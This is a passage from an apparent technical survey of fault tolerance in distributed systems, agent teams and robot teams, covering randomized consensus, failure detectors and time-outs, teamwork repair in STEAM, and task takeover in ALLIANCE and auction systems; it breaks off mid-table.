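Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, did without any assumption about timing. In a group of *N* members of whom up to *t* may crash, each round goes as follows:

1. Each member sends its current value to everyone and waits for *N* − *t* values.
2. If more than half of the whole group reported the same value to it, the member proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for *N* − *t* of these messages.
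3. A member that receives more than *t* proposals for a value decides on it. A member that receives at least one proposal adopts that value for the next round, and a member that receives only blanks tosses a coin.

Two members cannot propose different values in the same round, because each value would need a majority and any two majorities overlap. A member that receives *t* + 1 proposals for a value decides on it. Every other member misses at most *t* messages, so it sees at least one of those proposals and adopts the same value. In the next round everyone reports that value and decides on it.

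If nobody can decide, the group continues until enough coins match. This eventually happens with probability 1 as long as a majority keeps working, but it may take very long. *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2012) gave the first full proof for the case in which almost half the members may crash and an adversary who sees everything controls the order in which messages arrive. In this proof, each pair of rounds has at least a 1 in 2^(2*N*) chance of bringing the group to agreement. This minimum is 1 in 256 for four robots and about 1 in a trillion for twenty. Ben-Or showed that the expected number of rounds stays constant if *t* grows no faster than the square root of *N*.

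Aguilera and Toueg proved that if a third or more of the members may crash, the adversary can exploit a single shared coin to keep the group undecided forever with probability at least one half. This can happen even though everyone who tosses the coin gets the same result, which would seem to make agreement easier.

### Detectors that may be wrong

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, put timing into a separate component, the failure detector. Each member has one, which lists the peers it suspects of having crashed. The detector may suspect a healthy peer and later remove it from the list, and two members' lists may differ.

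Completeness requires that every crashed member eventually appears on every correct member's list of suspects and stays there. Accuracy limits wrong suspicions. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by suspecting everyone or accurate by suspecting nobody. The strictest form of accuracy forbids suspecting any member before it crashes, which is difficult or impossible in many real systems. Chandra and Toueg's main algorithm needs only a much weaker form of accuracy, in which there is one correct member that, from some moment on, no correct member suspects. The other correct members may remain under suspicion indefinitely.

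Time-outs can provide such a detector under partial synchrony. Every member regularly sends a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is still running. A member suspects any peer whose heartbeat does not arrive within the time-out. If a heartbeat from that peer arrives later, the member withdraws the suspicion and lengthens its time-out for that peer. After enough mistakes, the time-out exceeds the real limit on delay and the mistakes stop. Without such a limit, the mistakes could continue for ever, so this method does not contradict the 1985 result.

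The algorithm proceeds in rounds, with the members taking turns as coordinator:

1. Every member sends the coordinator its current preference and the number of the round in which it adopted that preference.
2. The coordinator waits for preferences from a majority, takes one with the highest round number and proposes it to everyone.
3. Each member waits until it receives the proposal or suspects the coordinator. If the proposal arrives, the member adopts it and answers yes. If it suspects the coordinator, it answers no. It then goes on to the next round.
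4. The coordinator waits for answers from a majority. If all of these are yes, it announces the decision, and every member that receives the announcement relays it to the others before acting on it.

Suppose robots A, B and C must choose which wing to inspect first. A prefers west, while B and C prefer east. A coordinates round 1, receives B's preference and proposes west. B adopts west and answers yes. Counting its own yes, A has two answers out of three, so it announces west, but the announcement travels slowly. C has heard nothing from A and wrongly suspects that it has crashed. B then coordinates round 2 and compares its own preference for west, adopted in round 1, with C's original preference for east. B must propose west because that preference is more recent. C's mistake adds a round but doesn't change the decision.

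Any later coordinator would also have to propose west, because the majority it consults must include at least one robot that accepted west in round 1. As long as a majority of the robots are correct, the coordinator will not wait forever for answers.

No algorithm can avoid this requirement with a detector that is accurate only eventually. For example, a team might have two robots in the north wing, two in the south wing, and a protocol meant to survive two crashes. If either pair crashed, the other would have to decide alone. If nobody crashes but messages between the wings become very slow, each pair can suspect the other and decide alone, the north pair to continue and the south pair to return. Once the messages arrive, all four robots withdraw their suspicions, so the detector has met its requirements, but the team has made two different decisions.

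### Setting the time-out

Designers still have to choose how long a member should wait before it suspects a peer. Suppose a robot sends one heartbeat a second, the network loses 1 percent of them independently, and the others always arrive on time. A peer that suspects the robot after one missing heartbeat will raise about 36 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three missing in a row reduces this to about one false alarm every 280 hours, because the probability of losing three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million.

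| Misses in a row before suspicion | False alarms for one healthy robot | Detection time after a crash, plus the allowance for message delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 36 an hour | up to 1 second |
| 2 | about one in 2.8 hours | 1 to 2 seconds |
| 3 | about one in 280 hours | 2 to 3 seconds |
| 4 | about one in 3 years | 3 to 4 seconds |

Each extra miss required makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer and delays detection by one second. A team of four robots that all monitor one another has twelve such connections, so the three-miss rule produces about one false alarm a day across the team.

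Real losses often come in bursts, and false alarms are then far more frequent than the table shows. If a robot passes behind a thick wall once an hour and loses contact for five seconds, the three-miss rule raises a false alarm every hour. To avoid this, the time-out would have to be longer than the usual outage.

Neither the number of false alarms nor the share of time a detector is right fully measures its accuracy. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, compared a detector that alternates between 12 time units of trust and 4 of wrong suspicion with one that alternates between 3 and 1. Both are right 75 percent of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes, which matters if every suspicion triggers a disruptive reorganization. They measured three things: how long detection takes, how much time passes between mistakes, and how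 long each mistake lasts.

They also found a flaw in the usual way of timing heartbeats, which restarts the timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If one heartbeat arrives unusually fast, the timer for the next starts early and is more likely to run out before that next heartbeat arrives. And if a robot's last heartbeat before a crash takes ten seconds to arrive, its arrival restores trust in a robot that stopped ten seconds ago.

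Chen and colleagues instead set the deadline for each heartbeat a fixed time after its scheduled sending. With one heartbeat a second and an allowance of half a second, the monitoring robot detects any crash within 1.5 seconds. A heartbeat that arrives ten seconds after it was sent no longer counts, because newer ones are already overdue. Among detectors with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time, this one is the most likely to be right about a healthy peer at a random moment. The basic version needs synchronized clocks, but the researchers also developed one that does not.

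### Asking other members to check

Monitoring every member from every other becomes expensive in large groups. With 1,000 members, it takes 999,000 heartbeats per period. Sending all heartbeats to one central computer takes far fewer, but that computer can become overloaded or fail. Gupta, Chandra and Goldszmidt (2001), in *On Scalable and Efficient Distributed Failure Detectors*, spread the work by having each member check one randomly chosen peer per period:

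1. The member sends the peer a ping, a short message that asks for a reply.
2. If no reply arrives within the worst-case round-trip time, the member picks *k* other members at random and asks them to ping the same peer and pass on any reply.
3. If there is still no reply by the end of the period, it declares the peer failed.

The indirect pings help when the peer is healthy but its connection to the first member is poor. Repeating the direct ping would use the same poor connection.

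In a large group of *n* members, let *q* be the fraction that are working. A given member escapes all pings in one period with probability of about (1 − *q*/*n*)^*n*, or *e*^(−*q*). The probability that somebody checks it is therefore 1 − *e*^(−*q*), and the expected time until somebody detects its crash is the period *T* divided by that probability:

*T* · *e*^*q* / (*e*^*q* − 1)

Detecting a crash takes an average of about 1.58 *T* when nearly all members are working and 1.75 *T* when 15 percent have crashed. Lost messages do not lengthen this time, because a crashed member would not have answered anyway. Detection time has no firm upper limit. With nearly all members working, about 0.7 percent of crashes go unnoticed for five whole periods.

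Lost messages cause false alarms. A direct check needs two successful messages and an indirect one needs four. With 1 percent loss, *k* = 3 and every member working, all the checks of a healthy peer fail with probability (1 − 0.99²) × (1 − 0.99⁴)³, or about 1.2 in a million. If the period is one second, the group wrongly declares a given member failed about once in 230 hours. The three-miss rule has a similar false-alarm rate, but here the decision takes only one period once a check begins. A group of 1,000 makes a wrong declaration about every 14 minutes. The whole group sends only a little over 2,000 messages per period, and the load on each member does not grow with group size.

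These figures again assume independent losses. Gupta and colleagues suggested announcing a suspicion and then waiting before declaring a failure, which gives other members time to contact the suspect. *SWIM* (Gupta and Motivala, 2002) described a protocol for tracking a group's members. By 2016 Uber had used it in production for several years, according to a note on the paper's web page. PANDA, a 2026 system for teams of language-model agents, also uses the 2001 detector.

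A reply to a ping shows only that a member can communicate. The east robot with the clouded camera would answer every ping and keep sending heartbeats, so neither would reveal its partial failure.

### What a wrong suspicion costs

The mildest consequence of wrongly suspecting the north robot is duplicated work, because another robot takes over its rooms and the two photograph the same pipes. If each false alarm wastes five minutes, requiring two misses in the heartbeat example wastes about 108 seconds per hour, while requiring three wastes about one second. Waiting for the third miss delays the detection of each real crash by only one second, so it is well worth doing here. Repeating work can also be dangerous. If the task is to open a valve by a further quarter turn, a second robot that repeats it leaves the valve in the wrong position.

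A wrong suspicion can also give the group two leaders. If the north robot is assigning corridors and loses radio contact for a few seconds, the others may appoint the east robot while the north robot still acts as leader. If leaders can give orders without the agreement of a majority, the two could send different robots into the same narrow corridor. Chandra and Toueg's algorithm allows several coordinators at once, but it prevents conflicting decisions because each coordinator needs a majority.

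Some systems avoid the confusion by removing every member they suspect, even healthy ones. Chandra and Toueg describe how Isis, a toolkit for building fault-tolerant distributed programs, forced a wrongly suspected process out of all its groups, so the detector never appeared wrong to the application. But every mistake removed a healthy member, and too many could shut down the system, so Isis used a time-out of more than ten seconds. Chandra and Toueg could set their time-out closer to the average message delay, because a premature suspicion in their algorithm only delays the decision.

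## Software agents that repair their own teamwork (1990 to 2010)

A heartbeat or a ping can show that an agent has stopped, but not that it is following a different plan from its teammates. This became a practical problem in the 1990s, when researchers built teams of software agents with their own goals and plans. In one military training simulator, each agent piloted a helicopter in a company of up to eight. The company flew to a holding point, waited while one or two scouts looked for the enemy, and then moved forward to attack.

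Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) lists nine breakdowns from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one, a scout helicopter crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Several others happened without a crash. One commander broke off an attack and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. One pilot processed its orders before the others did and left without them. In another run, the orders named no scout, so the company waited for a report that nobody would send. The programmers had written a separate coordination plan for each situation they foresaw, and they had to add another after each new breakdown.

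### What a joint commitment requires

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes had already asked in *On Acting Together* (1990) what makes a team more than a set of agents whose actions fit together. Cohen and Levesque point out in *Teamwork* (1991) that drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by signs and rules, but nobody would call that teamwork. They contrast this with a convoy in which driver A leads driver B until B recognizes the way home. If each intends to do his part as long as the other does, A has to give up the goal when he realizes he doesn't know where B lives, and nothing in this arrangement stops him from speeding away. If B recognizes the road, he may pull over to enjoy the view without telling A.

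The convoy can break up merely because such private discoveries are possible. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A can no longer lead him. When B stops with car trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

Treating the team as one large agent doesn't solve the problem. A single agent drops a goal once it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, so a team would drop its goal once its members mutually believed the same, meaning that each believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. But the first member to find out has to drop the goal before the others know. Letting members quit as soon as they are no longer sure of one another would be worse, because any doubt about a teammate would dissolve the team.

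Levesque and colleagues therefore require only a "weak goal" of each member. A member has a weak goal to achieve *p* if one of three conditions holds:

- It does not believe that *p* is true, and it wants *p* to become true.
- It believes that *p* is true, and it wants the team to believe this mutually.
- It believes that *p* can never be true, and it wants the team to believe this mutually.

The members are jointly committed to *p* if they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true and that they all want it. They must also keep *p* as a weak goal, and mutually believe that they do, until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible, or irrelevant because the reason for pursuing it no longer holds. In the convoy, B now has to signal that he knows the way. Until he does, A goes on assuming that B is following.

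An agent may therefore keep working on a goal that a teammate already knows is futile. Levesque and colleagues consider this rational, because the agent can rely on its teammate to tell it. If members quit as soon as they suspected the goal was futile, the joint effort would collapse.

The theory assumes that members can always establish mutual belief, which is doubtful on a network that loses messages. When agent A sends agent B a message, A needs an acknowledgement that it arrived, B needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on, so the last message is always unconfirmed. Practical systems use an approximation, such as treating an acknowledged message as mutually believed.

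### Replacing a member that cannot fill its role

Tambe built this theory into STEAM, a set of 283 general rules that each agent has in addition to its knowledge of flying or fighting. STEAM marks certain plans as team plans. To start one, the leader broadcasts a request and repeats it if the replies don't arrive in time. Nobody begins until every member has confirmed, which prevents a pilot from leaving early. To end a team plan, an agent must first tell the others why. For example, a pilot that sees tanks on the route announces that the flight plan is over and gives the tanks' position and direction, so that the whole company can avoid them.

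Each team plan also specifies how it depends on the members' roles. Some plans need every role, as when the company waits while the scouts look ahead. Others need only one working member. One role can also depend on another, as when helicopters in formation follow a leader. If the loss of a role makes the plan impossible, the whole team commits itself to a repair:

1. Each agent compares its own abilities, and those of its teammates, with what the empty role requires.
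2. It rules out any candidate whose present role is already critical to the team.
3. A remaining candidate announces that it is taking over the role. The leader of a subteam can volunteer the whole subteam.
4. The new holder of the role drops any less critical duties that conflict with it.

When the orders name no scout, for example, the agents detect that a necessary role is empty, and a subteam able to scout fills it. If no substitute exists, the team declares a complete failure and flies home together. Tambe reports that STEAM handled all nine breakdowns, but after the scout crashed, the team could only retreat in this way, which is fail-safe behaviour rather than masking in the terms used earlier.

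Announcing every change would take a great many messages. A STEAM agent therefore reports a fact only if

*τ* × *C*ₘ > *C*꜀

where *τ* is the probability that its teammates don't already know the fact, *C*ₘ is the cost to the team if they act without it, and *C*꜀ is the cost of the message. If there is a 10 percent chance that they don't know, the message is worth sending when poor coordination would cost more than ten times as much as the message. In good visibility, pilots didn't announce that they had reached a point on the route, because the others could see this for themselves. They did announce enemy tanks, because a mistake would be so costly. STEAM estimated the probabilities only as low, medium or high, and designers had to supply the costs.

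Tambe compared this rule with two simpler ones. A team that always communicated sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six helicopters the simulation could no longer run in real time on one workstation. A team that sent only the most important messages got stuck on the way to the battle position. In a second simulation, in which escort helicopters protected transport helicopters, a team that similarly limited its messages completed its mission with only one or two. But the team behaved incorrectly when the transports arrived late at the meeting point.

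The transport team used all 283 rules unchanged. A team for RoboCup, a tournament that includes simulated football, at first used only 110, partly because its players couldn't recognize when a teammate had failed, for example in making a pass. STEAM can fill an empty role only if the agents detect that it is empty.

### Noticing that a teammate is following another plan

A duty to report discoveries doesn't help if an agent fails to make one. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, describe a case with two attack helicopters and a scout. At one waypoint, the attackers were supposed to land and wait while the scout flew ahead. One attacker's sensor missed the waypoint, so the helicopter flew on behind the scout. It had nothing to report, because as far as it knew the flight was not over. Human observers noticed the problem quickly because only one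 attacker had landed.

Socially attentive monitoring gives agents a similar ability. It checks the relationships between agents instead of their progress towards a goal. Kaminka and Tambe, in *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK* (1999), argue that this is often much easier. An observer can see that the cars in a convoy are driving in different directions without knowing where any of them should be going. The method has four steps:

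1. The monitoring agent watches a teammate and marks every plan in its library that fits the teammate's behaviour.
2. It chooses one of the possible plans for each agent, which gives a hypothesis about the whole team.
3. It compares these plans, starting with the most general level. Everyone should be following the same team plan, so any difference is a failure.
4. It works out what each agent must believe in order to follow its plan, and looks for contradictions.

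In the example, the attacker still in the air sees that its teammate has landed. An agent starts the "wait" plan only if it believes it has reached the waypoint, so the flying attacker can infer what it missed and land as well.

The second step is difficult because different plans can look the same from outside:

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the route | Fly | Flies |
| Wait at the waypoint | Land | Flies |
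| Halt as ordered | Land | Lands |
| Join the scout | Fly | Lands |

A monitor can choose the hypothesis in which the agents agree most. If it has marked every plan that fits, this never raises a false alarm, because when all the agents really are following the same plan, there is always a hypothesis in which they agree. But it can miss real disagreements. Choosing the hypothesis with the least agreement never misses a real disagreement, but it does raise false alarms.

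Kaminka and Tambe tested both choices on all eight combinations of the three agents detecting or missing the waypoint. In six of these, the agents end up on different plans. In the other two, they agree because all three detected the waypoint or all three missed it.

| Monitor | Hypothesis chosen | Disagreements detected, out of 6 | False alarms in the other 2 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | Most agreement | 4 | 0 |
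| One attacker | Least agreement | 6 | 2 |
| Scout | Most agreement | 6 | 0 |
| All three | Most agreement | 6 | 0 |

The attacker missed the two cases in which both attackers were on one plan and the scout was on the other, because the scout flies in both plans. In the central algorithm, one agent applies both hypotheses and treats the result as certain only if both give the same one. The attacker could then be certain in four of the eight cases and had to check the rest, for example by asking. Kaminka and Tambe proved that no fixed rule based only on how much the agents agree lets a single monitor avoid both kinds of error.

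The scout did better here because it could tell from the attackers' behaviour which of the two plans they were following. It would have more trouble telling "fly the route" from "join the scout", since the attackers fly in both. The distributed algorithm therefore has every member monitor its teammates and choose the hypothesis with the most agreement.

This algorithm can detect every disagreement without any agent watching the whole team. For any two plans in the first table, at least one agent behaves visibly differently under one than under the other, and Kaminka and Tambe call it a key agent for that pair. Suppose some members are flying the route while others are waiting at the waypoint. An attacker is a key agent here. If it is flying the route, the waiting members can see that it isn't waiting, and if it has landed to wait, the members on the route can see that it isn't flying. If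 it is following a third plan, its behaviour can't fit both of the others, so at least one group will notice.

Each member therefore has to watch only one key agent per pair of plans. The scout and one attacker cover all six pairs in the table, and would still be enough if the team had ten attackers.

The guarantee holds only if every member can see the key agents, the monitors consider every plan that an agent might be following, and the whole team is supposed to follow the same plan. It also covers only disagreements. If all three helicopters miss the waypoint, they still agree with one another, so none of them detects a failure. A common-cause failure can therefore defeat this method, just as it defeats voting. Diagnosing a failure is harder than detecting it. In one test, both attackers missed the scout's call to join it. The scout detected the disagreement but wrongly inferred that headquarters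 had ordered them to halt.

In RoboCup, play was too fast for agents to diagnose and repair every failure, so Kaminka and Tambe analysed match records afterwards. They measured how long a group of players took to agree again after one of them switched to a new plan. The defenders of their 1997 team took an average of 57.5 time steps without messages and 6.8 with them, in matches of 6,000 steps. For the 1998 team, the averages were 13.0 and 4.0.

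Losing communication also increased the 1997 team's average margin of defeat against a fixed opponent from 3.38 goals to 4.36. The 1998 team's margin rose from 1.53 to 2.13, a difference that could be due to chance. Kaminka and Tambe argue that the newer players depended less on messages from teammates because they were better at observing the game for themselves.

### Watchers, brokers and copies

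Once a failure is detected, a team of agents can leave the repair to outside software. In *The Adaptive Agent Architecture*, Kumar and Cohen describe Hägg's sentinels (1997) as external agents that monitor a system's progress, diagnose problems and start the recovery. In *A Proposed Approach for Handling Exceptions in Multi-Agent Systems* (1998), Klein and Dellarocas developed a similar idea into a shared service, which they compare to a "coordination doctor".

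When an agent joins the system, it first gives the service a description of its normal behaviour. The service looks up the ways that kind of behaviour can fail and creates a sentinel for each. Suppose agent A is waiting for data from B, B for data from C, and C for data from A. Each needs the data it is waiting for, so none can tell from its own situation that the wait will never end. A sentinel that looks at the whole system can detect the circular wait.

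The service then queries the agents, for example about whose output they are waiting for, and works through a tree of possible diagnoses. It looks up general remedies for the most likely diagnoses and fills in the details. For the circular wait, it could replace one agent with another that needs different inputs. Klein and Dellarocas had collected about 100 diagnoses and 300 remedies. A diagnosis is still a guess, which the service can often confirm only by trying the remedy.

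Kumar and Cohen instead have the agents cover for one another. Their system depends on brokers, agents that pass each request to another agent able to handle it. With only one broker, its failure can stop the whole system. They therefore make the brokers a team that is jointly committed to reconnecting any registered agent that loses its connection, and to keeping a set number of brokers running. In their test, a client sends requests that only a "distance agent" can answer. The client is registered with broker 2 and the distance agent with broker 3, and the team must have three brokers. The recovery goes as follows:

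1. When the two agents register, their brokers pass on the agents' names and addresses to the rest of the team.
2. The researchers shut down broker 3. At least one of the other brokers finds that it cannot reach broker 3, concludes that the distance agent has lost its connection, and tells its teammate.
3. Brokers 1 and 2 both try to contact the distance agent at the stored address. It accepts broker 1 and refuses any later offer.
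4. Broker 1 announces that it has succeeded, and broker 2 stops trying.
5. Broker 1 asks the distance agent what it can do. The system can now resend any request that broker 3 left unfinished.
6. The team is still one broker short. Broker 2 knows that the client is able to start a new broker and asks it to do so. The new broker then joins the team.

Kumar and Cohen had to change the theory of joint commitment to make this work. In the 1990 version, members are committed to one another as individuals. If one is lost, the others can no longer establish mutual belief with it, so they may drop the goal. Kumar and Cohen point out that this also applies to Tambe's helicopters. Kumar and Cohen's brokers are instead committed to the team itself, whoever its members are at the time.

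The system keeps working as long as one broker is left, whereas voting replicas need at least a majority. But it protects only against brokers that become unreachable, and a broker that passed on false addresses would mislead its teammates. Recovery restores the connections but not the conversations in progress. The distance agent may also receive the same request twice, so it must handle repeats safely.

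Brokers can replace one another because they all do the same job, but designers have to create substitutes for agents with unique jobs. In *Toward Fault-Tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2001), Guessoum, Briot and colleagues do this by copying the agents. Active copies all process every message, like the voting replicas described earlier, which allows fast recovery but multiplies the computing work. With passive copies, one copy does the work and regularly sends its state to the others, so another can continue from the last saved state if the first fails. Guessoum and colleagues chose passive copies because two active copies of an autonomous agent may make different decisions from the same messages.

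Copying every agent equally would waste resources, and an agent's importance can change while the system runs. A monitor on each computer therefore observes how the agents interact. The system estimates how strongly each pair of agents depend on each other, for example from the number of messages they exchange. The weight *w* of an agent is the sum of these values over all the other agents, and its number of copies is

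*r* + (*w* / *W*) × (*R* − *r*)

where *r* and *R* are the smallest and largest numbers of copies allowed and *W* is the maximum weight. If *r* is 1, *R* is 5 and *W* is 8, an agent with weight 8 gets five copies and one with weight 4 gets three.

The number of messages can be a poor measure of importance. An agent that raises a fire alarm once a year exchanges few messages, but its loss may do the most harm to the group. Guessoum and colleagues left open which events to count, and their test applications were still under development. Passive copies also don't correct an agent's wrong belief, because the new copy inherits that belief with the saved state.

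### Should each agent know how to repair the team?

Klein and Dellarocas argue that knowledge about repair belongs in a shared service. Problems such as circular waits concern the whole system, and the programmer of one agent cannot foresee every team in which it will work. If the knowledge is spread across the agents, changing a repair method may require changing many agents together, and the repair code can obscure what each agent normally does. Many agents are simple wrappers around older programs and cannot take part in sophisticated repairs.

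Kumar and Cohen object that using an outside service to watch a team is essentially a centralized solution. Klein and Dellarocas suggest running several copies of the service in case one fails. But the copies would have to agree on a remedy, or they could make conflicting changes to the same team.

A stronger argument for building repair into the agents is that each member knows its own plan for certain. In the monitoring experiments, the scout detected the two cases that the attacker missed because it knew which plan it was following. An outside observer that chose the hypothesis with the most agreement would miss both cases too, because it could not tell which plan the scout was following. An outside service could ask every agent for its plan, but only while communication works, and in some of the helicopter failures the radio had broken down.

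STEAM shows that developers can build repair into agents without rewriting it for each one. Like Klein and Dellarocas, Tambe separated general knowledge about coordination from knowledge about the task, but then installed the same coordination rules in every agent. This required changes to how the agents represent plans and shared information, and Tambe quotes the researcher Barbara Grosz's view that teamwork "cannot be patched on" later. Klein and Dellarocas's shared service requires less of each agent, which only has to describe its behaviour, answer some questions and accept some changes to its actions.

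The evidence for the two approaches is hard to compare. Tambe and Kaminka measured their methods in simulations, mostly with agents from their own laboratory. Klein and Dellarocas relied on results from earlier systems that resolved conflicts between design agents, and were still planning tests on other kinds of teams. In *Towards robust multi-agent systems*, Parsons and Klein (2004) later applied the service to communication problems in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit offers. None of these studies tested both approaches on the same faults.

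The choice probably depends most on who builds the agents. A laboratory that designs a whole helicopter company can give every pilot the same rules for teamwork. In an open market, where agents come from many organizations, nobody can impose such rules, so a shared service with modest requirements is more practical.

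## Robots that take over a failed teammate's task (from 1994)

Kumar and Cohen's brokers could replace a lost member by starting a new one, but a team of robots usually has to manage with the robots it has. A robot stuck on a cable may also keep reporting that it is busy. Most early systems for robot teams assigned tasks and then assumed that each robot would finish its own. Parker (1994), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation*, introduced ALLIANCE, in which a robot instead keeps a task only as long as its work shows results.

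### Impatience and acquiescence

No robot in an ALLIANCE team gives orders. Each robot regularly broadcasts which task it is working on, and the others may use or ignore the message. For every task it can do, a robot keeps a number called its motivation, and it starts the task when this number reaches a threshold. "Impatience" is the rate at which the motivation grows, and "acquiescence" is the robot's readiness to give up a task it is not succeeding at.

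The full rule appears in a later paper by Parker, in *ALLIANCE* (1998). At each time step, the robot calculates

*m*(*t*) = [*m*(*t* − 1) + impatience] × *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*

Each of the last four factors is normally 1, but any of them can reset the motivation to zero:

- *a* is 0 if the robot's sensors indicate that the task does not need doing.
- *b* is 0 while the robot is busy with another task.
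- *c* is 0 at the moment the robot first hears that a particular teammate has started the task.
- *d* is 0 when the robot gives the task up.

A robot's impatience grows quickly when no teammate reports working on the task and slowly when one does. The slow rate applies only while the teammate's messages keep arriving, and only for a limited time. Each teammate can trigger the reset in *c* only once, because a robot that kept trying and failing could otherwise block the task for ever.

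A robot gives up its task if it has worked on it for a set time and a teammate has started the same task. After a longer time, it gives up even if no teammate has taken over, so that it can try something more useful.

Suppose the north robot starts on the north wing at minute 0, while the east robot has finished its own wing and is idle. The east robot's threshold is 100, and its slow and fast rates are 5 and 20 per minute. It treats a teammate as lost after two minutes without a message. At minute 6 the north robot either gets stuck but keeps broadcasting, or loses power and stops broadcasting.

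| Minute | East robot's motivation if the north robot is stuck | East robot's motivation if the north robot is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 |
| 9 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 | 80 |
| 11 | 55 | 100: takes over |
| 20 | 100: takes over | |

The east robot takes over the wing 5 minutes after the north robot loses power, but 14 minutes after the north robot gets stuck. If the north robot is set to yield after 15 minutes of work, it gives up the wing as soon as the east robot reports that it has started. If the east robot had been busy elsewhere, its motivation would have stayed at zero, and the wait would have begun only when it became free.

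The method can handle some partial failures that a heartbeat would miss. In one of Parker's examples, robot A unloads boxes from a truck and robot B carries them to a conveyor belt. A's camera gets dirty, so A can no longer find the boxes, though it keeps trying. B detects that no more boxes are arriving, and its impatience rises until it starts unloading them itself.

This works because B can observe the result of A's work. The inspection robot's clouded camera is harder to detect. If its teammates use the map to judge whether a room still needs inspection, its false marks set factor *a* to 0 and no other robot takes over. ALLIANCE assumes that robots don't lie, but it has no special protection against a robot that is mistaken about its own results.

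### Cleaning up a spill and pushing a box

Parker tested ALLIANCE on three small wheeled robots called GREEN, BLUE and GOLD. They had to find two mock spills of hazardous waste in a closed room, carry the spilled objects to a goal, and regularly return to the entrance to report progress. In a typical run without failures, GREEN located the spills by following the walls. GREEN then moved the left spill and BLUE moved the right one, while GOLD made the reports.

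When the researchers obstructed GREEN during its search, BLUE became impatient and took over the search. BLUE's side sensors had failed in earlier runs, so it could not follow the walls. Instead, it used a less reliable method, wandering in each of four directions for a fixed time. GREEN then gave up its own search. A team can therefore benefit from having a second method for a task as well as a second robot to do it.

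In another run the researchers removed BLUE while it was moving the right spill. GOLD took over that spill. This left no robot making the reports, so GREEN and GOLD had to interrupt their carrying to make them. The team carried out more than 50 logged runs of the clean-up mission. The published traces are of typical individual runs, so they show that takeover works but not how often it fails.

In a second test, described in Parker's *Adaptive Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams*, robots had to push a long box a little at one end and then at the other. Two wheeled robots started at opposite ends. When the researchers switched one off, the other paused for about 5 to 8 seconds, moved to the opposite end to push there, and kept alternating between the two ends. When the researchers returned the missing robot to the team, its partner went back to pushing one end.

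The researchers also replaced one of the wheeled robots with a slower, six-legged one. The remaining wheeled robot had a lower rate of impatience for this partner, so it pushed less often and did not try to take over the other end. If it had used the same rate as for a wheeled partner, it might have mistaken the slow robot for a failed one.

Designers can set these rates by hand, or the robots can learn them. In an extension called L-ALLIANCE, each robot records how long tasks take. It allows a teammate about as long as it would need itself, which is its own average time over recent attempts plus one standard deviation. The slow rate is the threshold divided by this time. The method assumes that past performance predicts future performance, and that any change a robot observes while a teammate is working was caused by that teammate.

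Parker also proved that, under certain conditions, the team completes its mission unless a robot fails. If one does fail, any tasks left undone are ones it was designed to do or ones that depend on those. The proof requires that every task has at least one robot that can do it, that every working robot makes at least a minimum amount of progress, and that no robot's actions increase the remaining work. It doesn't cover how long the mission will take.

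The last condition excludes some ordinary jobs. In Parker's example, two cleaning robots drop rubbish on the floor while emptying the bins. If they clean the floor first, they have to clean it again. Designers can prevent this by specifying the order in advance, but ALLIANCE has no general way to protect finished work from a later task.

### Auctioning the task

ALLIANCE robots don't negotiate, which means that a task may go to a poorly placed robot. Parker doubted that negotiation would work for physical robots with noisy sensors, frequent failures and unreliable radio. Gerkey and Matarić (2002), in *Sold!*, took up this challenge with an auction system called MURDOCH:

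1. An auctioneer, which is a program acting for a user or for an existing task, announces the new task to all robots that have the necessary equipment.
2. Each robot calculates how suitable it is, for example from its distance to the target.
3. The robots send these scores as bids.
4. After 1.5 seconds the auctioneer awards the best bidder a contract for a limited time.
5. The auctioneer monitors progress and renews the contract if the work is going well. If there is too little progress, or if the robot does not acknowledge a renewal, the auctioneer offers the task to others.

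A robot stops working when its contract expires without renewal, so if the radio link fails, the old and new holders can both work on the task only until the old contract runs out. The disadvantage is that a healthy robot also stops when it loses contact with the auctioneer, whereas an ALLIANCE robot would continue.

Gerkey and Matarić used this method to push a box towards a goal that the two pushing robots could not see. A third robot, the watcher, could see both the goal and the box. It auctioned separate tasks for pushing the left and right ends of the box, with contracts that lasted only 3 seconds. In one trial the researchers switched off a pusher, and the other continued alone, changing ends as the watcher directed. The researchers later switched the first pusher back on, and all three robots finished the job.

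They also tested a partial failure by disabling a pusher's motors but leaving its radio working, so the robot kept reporting that it could push. The watcher had to detect the lack of progress and exclude the robot from later offers.

The watcher can also fail, so it works under contract to a program acting for the user. If the watcher fails, this program looks for another robot able to watch and notifies the user if there is none. The program also needs a monitor.

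Each task goes to the best robot available at that moment, which can leave a worse choice of robots for later tasks. If the only robot with a laser is assigned a simple camera task, it may be busy when a laser task arrives a minute later.

### When messages are lost or robots die

In MURDOCH, the auctioneer auctions a task again. *Robust Multirobot Coordination in Dynamic Environments* (Dias, Zinck and colleagues, 2004) describes tests of TraderBots, a system in which robots can also resell tasks to one another. Each robot tries to maximize its profit, which is the payment for a task minus the cost of doing it. In the tests, the cost depended on how far a robot had to travel.

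Suppose visiting a certain room adds 12 metres to the north robot's route but only 5 metres to the east robot's. If the north robot pays the east robot the equivalent of 8 metres to take the task, the north robot saves 4, the east robot gains 3, and the team travels 7 metres less. A robot that discovers a fault in itself tries to pay others to take every task it can no longer complete, even at a loss.

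Dias and colleagues gave three robots 23 places to visit and ran each condition three times. In the partial-failure test, they switched off one robot's laser or added an error to its direction sensor. In the other tests, they blocked some of the messages between the robots.

| Condition | Average distance travelled (m) | Average visits completed |
|---|---|---|
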